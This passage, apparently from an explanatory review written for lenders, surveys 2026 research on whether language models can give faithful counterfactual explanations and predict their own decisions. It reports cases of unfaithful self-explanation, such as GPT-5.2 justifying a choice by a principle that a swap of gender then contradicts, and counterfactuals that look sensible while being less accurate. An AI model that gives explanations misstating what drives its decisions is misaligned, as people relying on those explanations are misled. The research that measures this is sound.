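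The most similar study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), used medical exam questions. It asked six models for the smallest realistic change to a patient's case that would make a particular different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3 per cent) succeeded. In one success, doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubled the correct dose of heparin. Of the failures, 57 per cent left the answer unchanged and 26 per cent changed too much of the case. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B answered 81.6 per cent of the original questions correctly but produced a valid counterfactual in only 10 per cent of its attempts. The best model, MedGemma 27B, succeeded in 63.3 per cent.

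These results agree with the earlier finding that small changes often fail, though the standard was stricter because a change also had to be plausible and limited in scope. Two of the six tested models, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 27B, judged plausibility, and no clinician checked their judgments. GPT-4o mini made 837 of the 900 judgments, so it must have judged many of its own attempts.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also added a sentence about a patient's race, sex and age to each question, and 20.3 per cent of the answers changed. This figure overstates the effect of irrelevant details because the added sentence sometimes contradicted the case, for example by describing a 25-year-old woman as a 45-year-old man. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed without the added sentence.

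Model size seems to help, at least among small models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the same model would classify them differently. Each doubling in size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between this skill and general ability, but their smallest open model had 27 billion parameters, while the smallest in this study had 1 billion.

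Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a counterfactual can look better without being more accurate. When a model named the most important evidence before editing it, its edits were smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they changed the model's decision less often. An officer who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore prefer the less reliable ones.

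Other research has found that models' explanations contain useful information about their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged a case and explained its decision in ordinary language. Other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, what it would decide in a case that differed in one or two features. With the explanations, the predictors made between 11 and 37 per cent fewer errors.

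A model's own explanations also helped predictors slightly more than explanations from a different model that had reached the same decision, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, explaining that it should avoid taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

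This is consistent with the results for self-generated counterfactuals. An explanation can correctly identify income as important, and so help people predict many decisions, even if the model cannot work out how much more income a particular applicant needs.

### Training models to predict their own decisions

Several research groups have tried to train models to identify what would change their decisions. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found the word that most influenced each of a model's decisions, replaced it with one that pointed to another answer, and trained the model on the results. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the share of one-word counterfactuals that changed the model's decision rose from 30 to 60 per cent for classifying the sentiment of short messages and from 5 to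 42 per cent for classifying news by topic. It fell from 24 to 19 per cent for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and rewarded two small models for mentioning the insertion only if it had changed their answer. The correlation between mentioning an insertion and being influenced by it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The skill transferred well to new sets of questions but only weakly, if at all, to a different kind of insertion. Training the models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer improved those predictions but not their explanations.

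Training can also change a model's decisions, which might make its predictions about itself out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a model to predict whether its answer would change if they removed a cue, such as a hint from the user. All the training examples described the model's behaviour before training. Training then shifted that behaviour slightly. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour in 63 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When the training did not also keep the model's behaviour close to the original, its predictions fitted the old behaviour better.

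Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of edits, taken from tests on real user conversations. The trained models were much better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, including on prompts from a new source. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that only read the conversation. Models trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did, so this experiment found no sign of special self-knowledge.

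These results may not apply to close decisions. Karvonen and colleagues excluded unstable behaviour and every edit that shifted the rate of a behaviour by between 15 and 50 percentage points. A borderline application is likely to produce both. Predicting the effect of a given edit is also easier than finding the smallest edit that changes the decision.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to a model can run the changed prompt instead of asking the model to predict its decision. A lender may lose that access if the provider withdraws the model before an applicant complains. The lender should therefore test a self-generated counterfactual before putting it in a refusal letter, and keep the results.
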